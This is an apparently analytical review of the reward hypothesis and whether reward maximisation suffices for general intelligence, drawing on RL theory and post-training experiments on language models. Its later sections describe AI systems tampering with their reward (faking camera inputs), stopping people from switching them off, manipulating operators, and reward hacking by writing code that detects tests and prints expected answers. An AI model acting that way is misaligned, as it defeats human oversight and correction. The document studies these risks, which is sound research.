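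A Markov reward cannot always express an aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this with a utility that grows more slowly than the return, such as its square root. The certain return then has a utility of about 2.2, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce such a utility across all sequences of states and actions, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. Any other Markov reward that ranks the sequences in the same order as the original can only rescale the return or shift it by a constant.

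This is because a gamble that is sensible for an agent that has earned a lot may be bad for one that has earned little, and a Markov reward cannot depend on past earnings. But this goal satisfies the four original axioms, so a reward with memory can express it. If an agent earns 4 and then 5, the square root of its total rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3. A designer can therefore give it rewards of 2 and then 1, by tracking only the running total. Abel and Ho mention work from 2025 that extends reinforcement learning by adding such a total to the decision problem, so that an agent can aim to keep a return within a certain range.

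Penalising variance is a more radical form of risk aversion. Suppose an agent scores each lottery by its mean return minus its variance. A certain 3 scores 3 and a certain 0 scores 0. A coin toss between them has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75. The agent therefore prefers a certain 0 to the coin toss, even though the toss can't leave it worse off. This preference violates the independence axiom, which seems more reasonable here than the agent's goal.

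Skalse and Abate's last class is modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. In any particular building, a designer could penalise the places with no way back, but the same penalties would be wrong in a building with different doors. Skalse and Abate prove that if a task really depends on what is possible, no single Markov reward works for it in every environment. They consider this a serious limit because RL is meant to let an agent learn in an environment that its designer does not know.

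A reward that depends on the whole history may not solve this problem either. If a robot walks through a door, stays in the next room and never tries the handle again, its history is the same whether or not the door has locked behind it. A utility function over its histories therefore has to give both cases the same score. Bowling and colleagues allow a designer to observe more than the agent does, so a designer who could see the lock could reward the robot correctly. If no one can see the lock, however, the instruction still makes sense but does not fit their definition of a goal as a preference over observed histories.

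### The Archimedean trap

The results so far concern what rewards depend on and how they add up. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, objects to using only real numbers as rewards, as traditional RL does. Real numbers have the Archimedean property: if you add any positive amount to itself often enough, the total exceeds any number you like. Alexander argues that some tasks involve values without this property, and concludes that traditional RL will probably not lead to AGI.

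A hypothetical robotic surgeon could make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly worse" always means a penalty larger by at least some fixed positive amount r, then n steps along the series the penalty has grown by at least n × r. It eventually exceeds any penalty assigned to killing the patient, so real numbers with a fixed gap r cannot represent these values.

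Alexander argues against replacing the infinite reward with a very large number, using an environment that has two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on, with the gap doubling each time. Its other presses give no reward. An agent that values these rewards correctly should keep pressing blue, because an infinite reward is worth any finite wait.

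If the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent eventually switches to red. After press 1,048,576, it would have to press blue another 1,048,576 times to earn the next million, while the same number of presses on red would earn 1,048,576. The designer could keep the agent on blue by doubling the large reward each time, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the correct behaviour into the reward. The designer can do this only because the example is so simple.

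His argument needs the fixed gap r. Without it, a designer could set the penalties for the surgeon's mistakes at ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and the penalty for killing the patient at 1. These penalties would rank every outcome correctly, although the differences between the later mistakes would become tiny. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but when outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the differences also matter.

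With uncertain outcomes, however, infinite values lead to extreme behaviour. A surgeon who considered death infinitely worse than any other outcome would choose an operation with a 1.000% risk of death over one with a 1.001% risk, even if the first left the patient in pain for life. Few patients would want that. People accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to the shops, even though they sometimes say that death should be avoided no matter what.

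The trap also depends on an unlimited lifetime. If an agent will press buttons at most N times, the designer can set the large reward at N + 1. One blue reward is then worth more than everything the red button could give, so the agent ranks its options as it would with an infinite reward. This works for the two buttons because their rewards are certain. If a press gave its reward only with some probability, and that probability could be arbitrarily small, no finite reward would be large enough in every case.

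Alexander anticipates the objection that his tasks are contrived. He replies that an AGI should at least be able to understand and attempt them, as people can, and he also offers a purely mathematical task, in which the agent writes down theories and gets more reward for logically stronger ones. His condition on AGI seems right, but it does not follow that the agent's training must have included infinite rewards. A person can understand the two buttons from a verbal description. A system that had learned language and mathematics through ordinary training might do so too, and then reason correctly about an infinite reward it had never received. The argument shows that real-valued rewards cannot specify some tasks, but not that an agent trained with such rewards cannot do those tasks.

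Alexander's own remedies would change what counts as RL. An agent could learn from comparisons between outcomes instead of numbers, or its rewards could come from a larger number system. He considers the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal quantities, the most promising, though he hesitates to call them practical. Allowing surreal rewards would extend the reward hypothesis to more goals, but it would also make it a different hypothesis. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) suggests that even standard versions of RL may not be equivalent. It shows that one natural way of translating agents between certain deterministic and random versions cannot work. "Reward maximiser" may therefore not name a single well-defined class.

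### Whether the description explains anything

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept that Bowling and colleagues have worked out when the hypothesis holds, but object that researchers take it for granted. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and should ask whether it does.

They question completeness, because some values may not be comparable. Someone may have no preference between a walk on the beach and a good breakfast. If they are indifferent, adding a free coffee to the breakfast should make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, the two experiences may be incomparable, and no single scale can represent that. An agent that has to choose will still pick one, but its choice may be arbitrary.

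They also question independence, citing a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

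Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of this kind by distinguishing people's behaviour from their goals. A person who chooses inconsistently may be making a mistake. But some people stand by their choices because they would bitterly regret losing a guaranteed million. One can restore independence by counting regret as part of the outcome, so that winning nothing in the first lottery is worse than winning nothing in the second. Such repairs are nearly always available, and the more freely one uses them, the less the hypothesis rules out.

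A similar exchange took place over whether animals have single goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that having many drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not refute the hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine them into one number, and if their importance changes with the situation, the situation can be part of the state. The difficulty, it argues, is that drives are minimum requirements. But a minimum requirement on an outcome can satisfy the four original axioms, for example with a utility of 1 for finding enough food and 0 otherwise. Problems can arise when the requirement applies to a probability. Keeping the chance of starving below 5%, for instance, can violate independence, as the taxi's energy budget did.

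Researchers have continued to look for axioms behind other kinds of behaviour. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives axioms for agents that choose partly at random, favouring better actions, and value randomness for its own sake. The paper acknowledges that its theorem can justify such behaviour only as far as the axioms are compelling, and that they do not explain why having a choice should be valuable. The five axioms behind Markov rewards are limited in the same way. They state what a goal must be like for a reward to express it, but not whether a capable system must have such goals.

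The hypothesis is also true in one uninformative sense. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is just a single policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. The reward can be 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, so even a robot that drives into the same wall all day maximises some reward.

Such a reward only restates the behaviour, so it would not help anyone predict what the robot will do in a new building. A reward can be more informative for a program that has learned a maze and always heads for the exit. If we suppose that the program maximises a reward for reaching the exit, we can predict that it will try another route when someone blocks the usual one. The supposition could be false, since the program may only have memorised its moves. A reward explains behaviour when it is simpler than the behaviour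 and predicts what the agent will do in new situations.

Even a good description of this kind does not specify how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose one robot values clean floors, and a designer gives a second robot a reward equal to each change in the first robot's utility. The two behave identically until they can tamper with the reward. Then, as with the delusion box, only the second robot has a reason to do so, because it seeks reward. Sutton's hypothesis may allow us to describe both robots as maximising reward, but only the second chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, agents that value something else can be generally intelligent, so agents that maximise reward in this stricter sense remain a special case.

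## Whether maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence

A reward can describe a goal perfectly without helping an agent reach it. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for curing a disease and 0 for everything else. This expresses the goal exactly, but an agent that starts by acting at random will almost certainly never receive the 1, so it has nothing to learn from. Even if Sutton was right that every goal can be expressed as a reward, it doesn't follow that pursuing a reward makes a machine intelligent.

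In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Sutton and a fourth colleague, all then at DeepMind, argue that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence. They hypothesise that an agent's intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A footnote distinguishes this hypothesis from Sutton's older one.

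### The argument from rich environments

To eat all year round, a squirrel whose only reward is avoiding hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals who might steal them. The reward doesn't specify memory or deception, but the squirrel needs both because its environment is complicated, and it would go hungry more often without them. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need language, to predict future messes from conversation, and social skills, to persuade small children to make less mess.

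A designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving a program a reward for each object it identifies. Silver and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the abilities associated with intelligence will arise without being rewarded directly, and that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

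Silver and colleagues argue that maximising reward is enough to produce knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Legg and Hutter tested an agent in many environments, each with its own reward. Silver and colleagues think a single reward in one environment can be enough if the environment is as varied as the natural world. For example, an animal that eats fruit meets a new tree every day and may also face injury, drought or an invasive species, so it has to solve many different problems to get the same reward.

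The main evidence in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems and found it hard to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them together, and discovered new openings, from a reward that was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess. This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce many connected abilities, but all of these abilities were for playing board games.

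The argument so far concerns what a successful agent would need to be able to do. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will, in practice, become generally intelligent if placed in complex environments. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

### Whether the claim is trivial

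TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Part of the argument is true by definition. If an environment gives high reward only to agents that can use language, every agent with high reward can use language. But this doesn't show that any learner will reach high reward. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might find a good beach and stay there, because the first steps towards founding a company would earn it fewer pebbles.

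The conjecture also becomes trivial if time is unlimited. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could control an agent well enough to count as an AGI. A learner that tried every program of that length and kept the one with the most reward would eventually find one at least as rewarding, but it would have to try about 10³⁰¹ programs. Evolution raises a similar problem. Silver and colleagues note that natural selection can be seen as maximising reproductive success. If that counts as maximising reward, human beings already prove that reward can be enough when the search has a whole planet and billions of years.

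The best reply is that Silver and colleagues mean a practical learner. Their agent has limited memory, and its environment keeps changing while it thinks, so a lion can attack before the agent has decided whether to run. These constraints give the conjecture substance, but Silver and colleagues set no limit on the experience or computation the agent may use. A defender could still blame any failure on an agent that was not powerful enough or an environment that was not rich enough.

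### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that maximising a single number could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it could produce every kind of generalisation, because an agent that sees only a total cannot tell what went into it. For example, if a cleaning robot's reward is its cleaning score minus its energy use, and it sees only the result, it cannot tell whether a low reward came from poor cleaning or high energy use.

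| Plan | Cleaning | Energy | Reward | Reward if energy counts a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean every room | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Clean the kitchen only | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.75 |

At first the robot should clean only the kitchen, but if electricity becomes cheap, it should clean every room. A robot that has recorded cleaning and energy use separately can work this out at once, while one that has seen only the combined totals, 2 and 4, has to learn again by trial and error.

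One could reply that the designer can keep the reward as one number and show the robot its cleaning score and energy use as ordinary observations, so that it could learn how each affects the total. Vamplew and colleagues discuss a related possibility, that an agent might develop internal rewards of its own. This seems to have happened in animals, which evolved separate drives for food, water and company even though evolution selected for reproduction alone. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do this, so building in several rewards from the start is more practical. That is a reason to prefer their design, but in giving it they concede that a single reward could be enough in principle.

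They also point out that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. This objection is about whether anyone should build such an agent, so it would be just as strong if the hypothesis were true.

### Parts of a mind that should not learn from reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the brain as several learning systems with different signals. In Vamplew and colleagues' summary of his account, one kind of dopamine signal concerns basic goals, another concerns carrying out movements, and a third corrects errors as a teacher would.

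Suppose a cleaning robot calculates its reward from what its vision system reports, and the vision system learns from that same reward. The easiest way to earn more reward would be for the vision system to report clean floors everywhere. The vision system would do better to learn from its errors in predicting the next camera image, because falsely reporting clean floors cannot reduce those errors. An agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward may therefore need to learn its beliefs from a signal other than reward.

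In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues write that an effective agent may also learn from other signals in its experience, for example by predicting its observations, if this helps it obtain reward later. The title then means only that reward is enough as the agent's goal. Many readers would understand it to make the stronger claim that reward is the only thing the agent needs to learn from.

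### Whether reward can teach an agent to build agents

Alexander proposes a test that Silver and colleagues did not consider. People can design RL agents, so an AGI should be able to as well. If reward is enough for every human ability, some environment should reward an agent for designing good RL agents. Rewarding the designer for each new agent would not work, because it would produce simple ones as fast as possible. The environment has to measure how good each new agent is.

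He also argues that checking abilities one at a time leads to an infinite regress. If researchers show that an RL agent can learn chess, they should then show that an RL agent can design an agent that learns chess, then that one can design an agent that designs such an agent, and so on. If RL agents cannot learn to design RL agents at all, while people can, reward is not enough for at least one human ability.

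The most promising reply is that people learned to design RL agents even though no environment was built to reward it. They did it for a salary, out of curiosity or to win at Go, and Silver and colleagues expect abilities to arise in this indirect way. Alexander anticipates this reply and answers that a clever agent might find a way to earn the reward without designing anything. But the same is true of every ability Silver and colleagues list. A squirrel, for example, could in principle find a food supply that required no memory. Alexander's argument shows that the conjecture is unproven and that a list of successes cannot prove it, but gives no reason to think that designing agents is harder to reward than other difficult work.

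### Language models as a test case

In 2021, Silver and colleagues acknowledged that predicting text had been very successful, but doubted that it could produce the full range of linguistic abilities, because people use language for a purpose, combine it with gestures and sight, and adapt it to events that no collection of text covers. They also argued that prediction cannot be enough for goal-directed intelligence, because it gives an agent no principle for choosing actions.

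Language models have since become the broadest AI systems, and their breadth came first from pretraining on prediction. This undermines the suggestion that reward maximisation is the natural route to general ability, although reward may still be enough, since two different methods could each be sufficient. Even if each correct prediction is called a reward, pretraining lacks the trial and error on which the conjecture depends. The model's prediction has no effect on what text comes next, and the model is shown the right word every time. Pretraining on a 1,000-word solution therefore provides 1,000 corrections, while the usual reward for reasoning problems is a single number for the whole solution, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

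*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no amount of later training, with or without reward, can bring out a capability that a model did not acquire in pretraining. Its evidence is a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The paper reasons that so few examples could hardly have taught the model to reason, so it must already have had the ability.

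So few examples could hardly have taught the model to reason, which means it must already have had the ability. On this view, no amount of later training, with or without reward, can bring out a capability that the model did not acquire in pretraining.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model's improvement after RL cannot settle whether maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence. The model may have learned something new, or it may only do more often what it could already do sometimes.

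### What base models can do with many attempts

To separate these possibilities, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts is about 92%. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise one of these two success rates and lower the other.

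| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 10% | 10% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with versions trained by RL on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts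 each.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass a set of tests. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

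In one training run, the share of training problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. But a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make models more reliable within the limits of the base model, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can extend those limits.

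This reliability matters a great deal under a performance-based definition of AGI. A user who cannot check the answers has little use for a model that is right once in 256 attempts. "Already present" is also a matter of degree, since even random typing has a tiny chance of producing any given proof.

### Why a learner needs some early successes

The training method explains much of this result. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL algorithm for language models, the model attempts the same problem several times. The algorithm then gives each attempt an advantage,

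(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the others has one of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of getting even one success in a group of eight.

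Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply the missing successes. They located each model's limit by giving it 256 attempts per problem, then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit before applying RL. They did this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On three sets of mathematics problems, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings. Training that includes RL can therefore move the limit, but part of the improvement came from the teacher's solutions.

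### Evidence that reward can build new procedures

Other researchers have reported that longer RL training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model failed to solve in many attempts. With ordinary language models, it is hard to know whether the pretraining data already contained the successful method. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

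The model learned to replace strings of letters with shorter ones, one rule at a time. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter and received a reward only if the final letter was right. The harder problems took too many single steps to fit within the answer length limit.

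With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the easiest group of test problems, 6.25% of the middle group and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. Combined steps overtook single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so most of the effect would not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

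Copying only the successful solutions worked less well, because they often contained invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses failed attempts. If an invalid step appears in three of four successful attempts but in all four failed ones, copying the successes reinforces it, while GRPO makes it less likely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. These results count against the view that RL can only bring out complete solutions the pretrained model already had. But the new procedures were compressed versions of steps the model had learned in pretraining, and the limit on answer length made them necessary. The pretrained model might have solved more of the hard problems if allowed longer answers.

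Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, helps reconcile the two sides. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu gave three small models different initial training, then the same RL training, which rewarded only fully correct sequences of two to four operations. The table gives their single-attempt success rates before and after RL.

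| Lessons before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the second row, all three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, yet two of them learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. The third, Gemma, did learn, although it had solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and RL built on those rare successes. Whether reward creates an ability or only strengthens one therefore depends on what the model can already do and how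 often it succeeds by chance.

### The era of experience

In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton wrote that they expected further progress to come mainly from agents that learn by interacting with the world over long periods, because there is a limit to what a machine can learn from human data. The essay develops an argument Silver and colleagues made in 2021, that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts would be unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

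The later experiments support part of this view by showing that a model trained with reward can learn procedures nobody demonstrated to it, at least when it already knows the component steps. They do not test the essay's main forecast, because they used short problems with checkable answers and models of at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of extended interaction with an environment may be one reason current RL methods did not go beyond the base models.

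Interaction could help with the shortage of early successes, because many practical tasks give partial feedback. A robot can see that it has removed half a stain, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gets no reward even if it is nearly right. But an agent that starts from a pretrained model achieves its first successes largely because the model learned from human text. If such agents became generally intelligent through experience, that would support the forecast of 2025, but it would not show that reward alone was enough.

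Showing that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence would take an agent that began without human data and became competent at a wide range of tasks. AlphaZero became competent at board games without human data. But it had the unusual advantage of learning by playing against itself, so even as a beginner it won about as often as it lost. An agent trying to cure a disease lacks this advantage because it has no opponent of its own standard.

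## What results about reward maximisers show about other general systems

Even if a machine could become generally intelligent by pursuing reward, other generally intelligent machines might pursue something else. Some of the best-known warnings about AGI come from results about reward maximisers, so they may not apply to these other machines. A result proved for a subclass extends to the whole class if the proof uses only properties that the whole class shares. For example, every square is a rhombus, a figure with four equal sides. The proof that a square's diagonals cross at right angles uses only the equal sides, so it works for every rhombus. The proof that the diagonals have the same length also uses the square's right angles, and the result is false for other rhombuses.

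The warning is that a capable reward maximiser would seize control of its reward and of anyone who might interfere with it. Whether this warning also applies to other general systems depends on the argument's assumptions.

### Why a reward maximiser might seize control of its reward

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a delusion box, a ready-made device for faking their own inputs. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, instead consider an agent that has to work out for itself where its reward comes from. In their example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Because the box is always right, a badly chosen measure cannot explain what the agent goes on to do.

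The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent receives 1, the first hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent has no reason to improve the world, because it can get reward by controlling what the camera sees.

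People would soon notice the paper and switch the agent off. To keep its reward high for years, the agent would have to stop them from interfering. Even if it were almost certain of success, it would benefit from using more energy to become slightly more certain, and people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

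Cohen explained the argument's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The last column below shows how far each assumption applies to systems other than reward maximisers.

| Assumption | Where it could fail | Which agents it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | narrow tasks that need no such hypotheses | those that learn their goal from a signal |
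| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows the value of information | agents designed to assume the worst | any capable planner |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended | chess, where "winning brings reward" is by far the simplest hypothesis | those that learn their goal from a signal |
| 4. Experiments cost little compared with what it could gain | agents with short horizons | any planner with something to test |
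| 5. Some available plan would protect its reward from interference | agents sealed off from the world | any agent, with "goal" in place of "reward" |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | agents little more capable than people | any very capable agent |

The first and third assumptions cover somewhat more than reward maximisers, because Cohen's definition of reward includes any observation that an agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. A robot that learned its owner's wishes from spoken praise might therefore fake the praise. Hibbard's robot, whose utility depends on the state of the floor in its model of the world, doesn't fit these assumptions. Its utility function already specifies clean floors, so covering a camera would give it no evidence about its goal.

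The third and fourth assumptions depend on each other. The cleaning robot with ten steps left had reason to try the delusion box if it thought there was more than about a 13% chance that the box existed. By the same calculation, a robot with a million steps left would have reason to try it if the chance was more than about 1.5 in a million. A bias strong enough to keep a short-sighted agent from trying the box may therefore be much too weak for a far-sighted one.

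Cohen himself designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it. If covering the camera earns 1 in one model and 0 in another, while honest work earns 0.6 in both, this agent works honestly.

### An agent that cares only about the current episode

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues described a reward maximiser that would gain nothing from power over the outside world. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and enters rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

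BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. Suppose the operator asks it for a cancer treatment. It could try to persuade the operator to go out and give it control of a hospital, but by then it would already have received all its rewards for the episode, so controlling the hospital would not increase its reward. Despite its short horizon, it can use what happened in every earlier episode to improve its model of the world.

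The guarantee has limits. BoMAI may at first use a model of the world in which outside events wrongly appear to affect its reward. In their 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues gave it a prior that restricts how much memory its models can use. They proved that it eventually learns that outside events don't affect its reward, but the proof relies on a further assumption that they supported with evidence and did not prove.

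BoMAI might still manipulate the operator into entering a high reward for a bad answer. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this would be bad but not a disaster, because the damage would be limited to the operator's mind. So an agent can have an incentive to tamper with its reward without having one to take over the world. An incentive to take over requires a longer horizon or a way to influence the outside world before the rewards arrive.

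### Whether training with reward produces an agent that wants it

AIXI and BoMAI maximise reward by definition. Developers of language models use reward to adjust a network, which might come to pursue something other than reward. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained with RL do not, in general, optimise for reward.

He was mainly considering policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. If a robot receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the processes that recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. It strengthens a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward helped to produce the action. Once the robot cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press a button that gives it reward, because being rewarded for pressing it would make the robot care less about tidying.

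Training selects for behaviour that earns high reward. But in training, reward coincides with full bins and tidy rooms, so training selects equally for agents that pursue reward, full bins or tidy rooms. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but did not make people care mainly about doing so.

Drexler had made a related distinction in 2019 between an RL system, which uses rewards as information for improving an agent, and the agent it produces. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes the agent. If training stops at deployment, only the first kind of goal continues to operate. People keep learning, so both kinds operate in them at once.

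In the interview, Cohen answered Turner's argument by saying that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to discover what counts as success in each one. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with that observation. He also doubted that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He considered evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and is shaped only by lives people have actually lived. An RL algorithm can test a policy on imagined situations, whereas evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks before they were invented.

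The point about video games is persuasive for agents that must discover new goals themselves. It is less persuasive for a system that receives its tasks as written instructions, because it can determine what to do without using a score.

Steven Byrnes expects AGI to resemble the human brain more than a network trained by policy gradients. Such an agent would imagine possible futures, estimate how good each would be, and choose the most promising plan, while new rewards kept correcting its estimates. For example, an owner might press a reward button after inspecting a robot's work. In 90 of 100 shifts, the floor is clean and the owner presses the button. In five, the floor is clean but the owner forgets to press it, and in the other five, the floor is dirty but looks clean, so the owner presses it. An estimate based on the button predicts the reward every time, while one based on the floor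 is right only 90% of the time. The robot therefore learns from the corrections to value button presses, and it could plan to take the button even if it had never touched it.

In 2025 Byrnes applied this reasoning to Silver and Sutton's plan for an "era of experience". They had suggested basing rewards on measurable signals, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and using people's feedback to adjust which signals count. Byrnes objected that a capable agent trained this way would care about the signals, not the people behind them. It could increase its reward by faking the measurements or pressuring the person who gives feedback, and would have reason to resist adjustments that lowered its expected reward. He thinks human kindness depends on innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write as a reward function.

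The two positions are partly compatible. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that trained systems will come to resemble it. Which argument better fits a future AGI depends mainly on how far the system relies on explicit planning with estimates that reward keeps correcting. Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent that never stops learning, while Turner's is strongest for a network that developers train and then freeze.

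### Experiments on language models

One of Turner's original arguments is weaker for language models, as he has since acknowledged. He argued that training could not strengthen thoughts about reward in his robot, because the robot had no concept of reward early in training. A pretrained language model was already trained on text about rewards and grading.

Many models reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing what the developers wanted. A programming model might, for instance, write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where unintended actions could score highly. Every model exploited most of the settings at a non-negligible rate, and RL training for reasoning substantially increased that rate. *Steering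 RL Training* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, learned to reward hack during RL without being prompted to.

A model that hacks its reward may be repeating a trick that training strengthened, or it may be working out what the grader will accept and aiming for that, so hacking does not show that reward is its goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes something closer to a habit. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters moved around simple text-based worlds. Early in training, they found a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before encountering the safe one. Prompting them to explore did not solve the problem.

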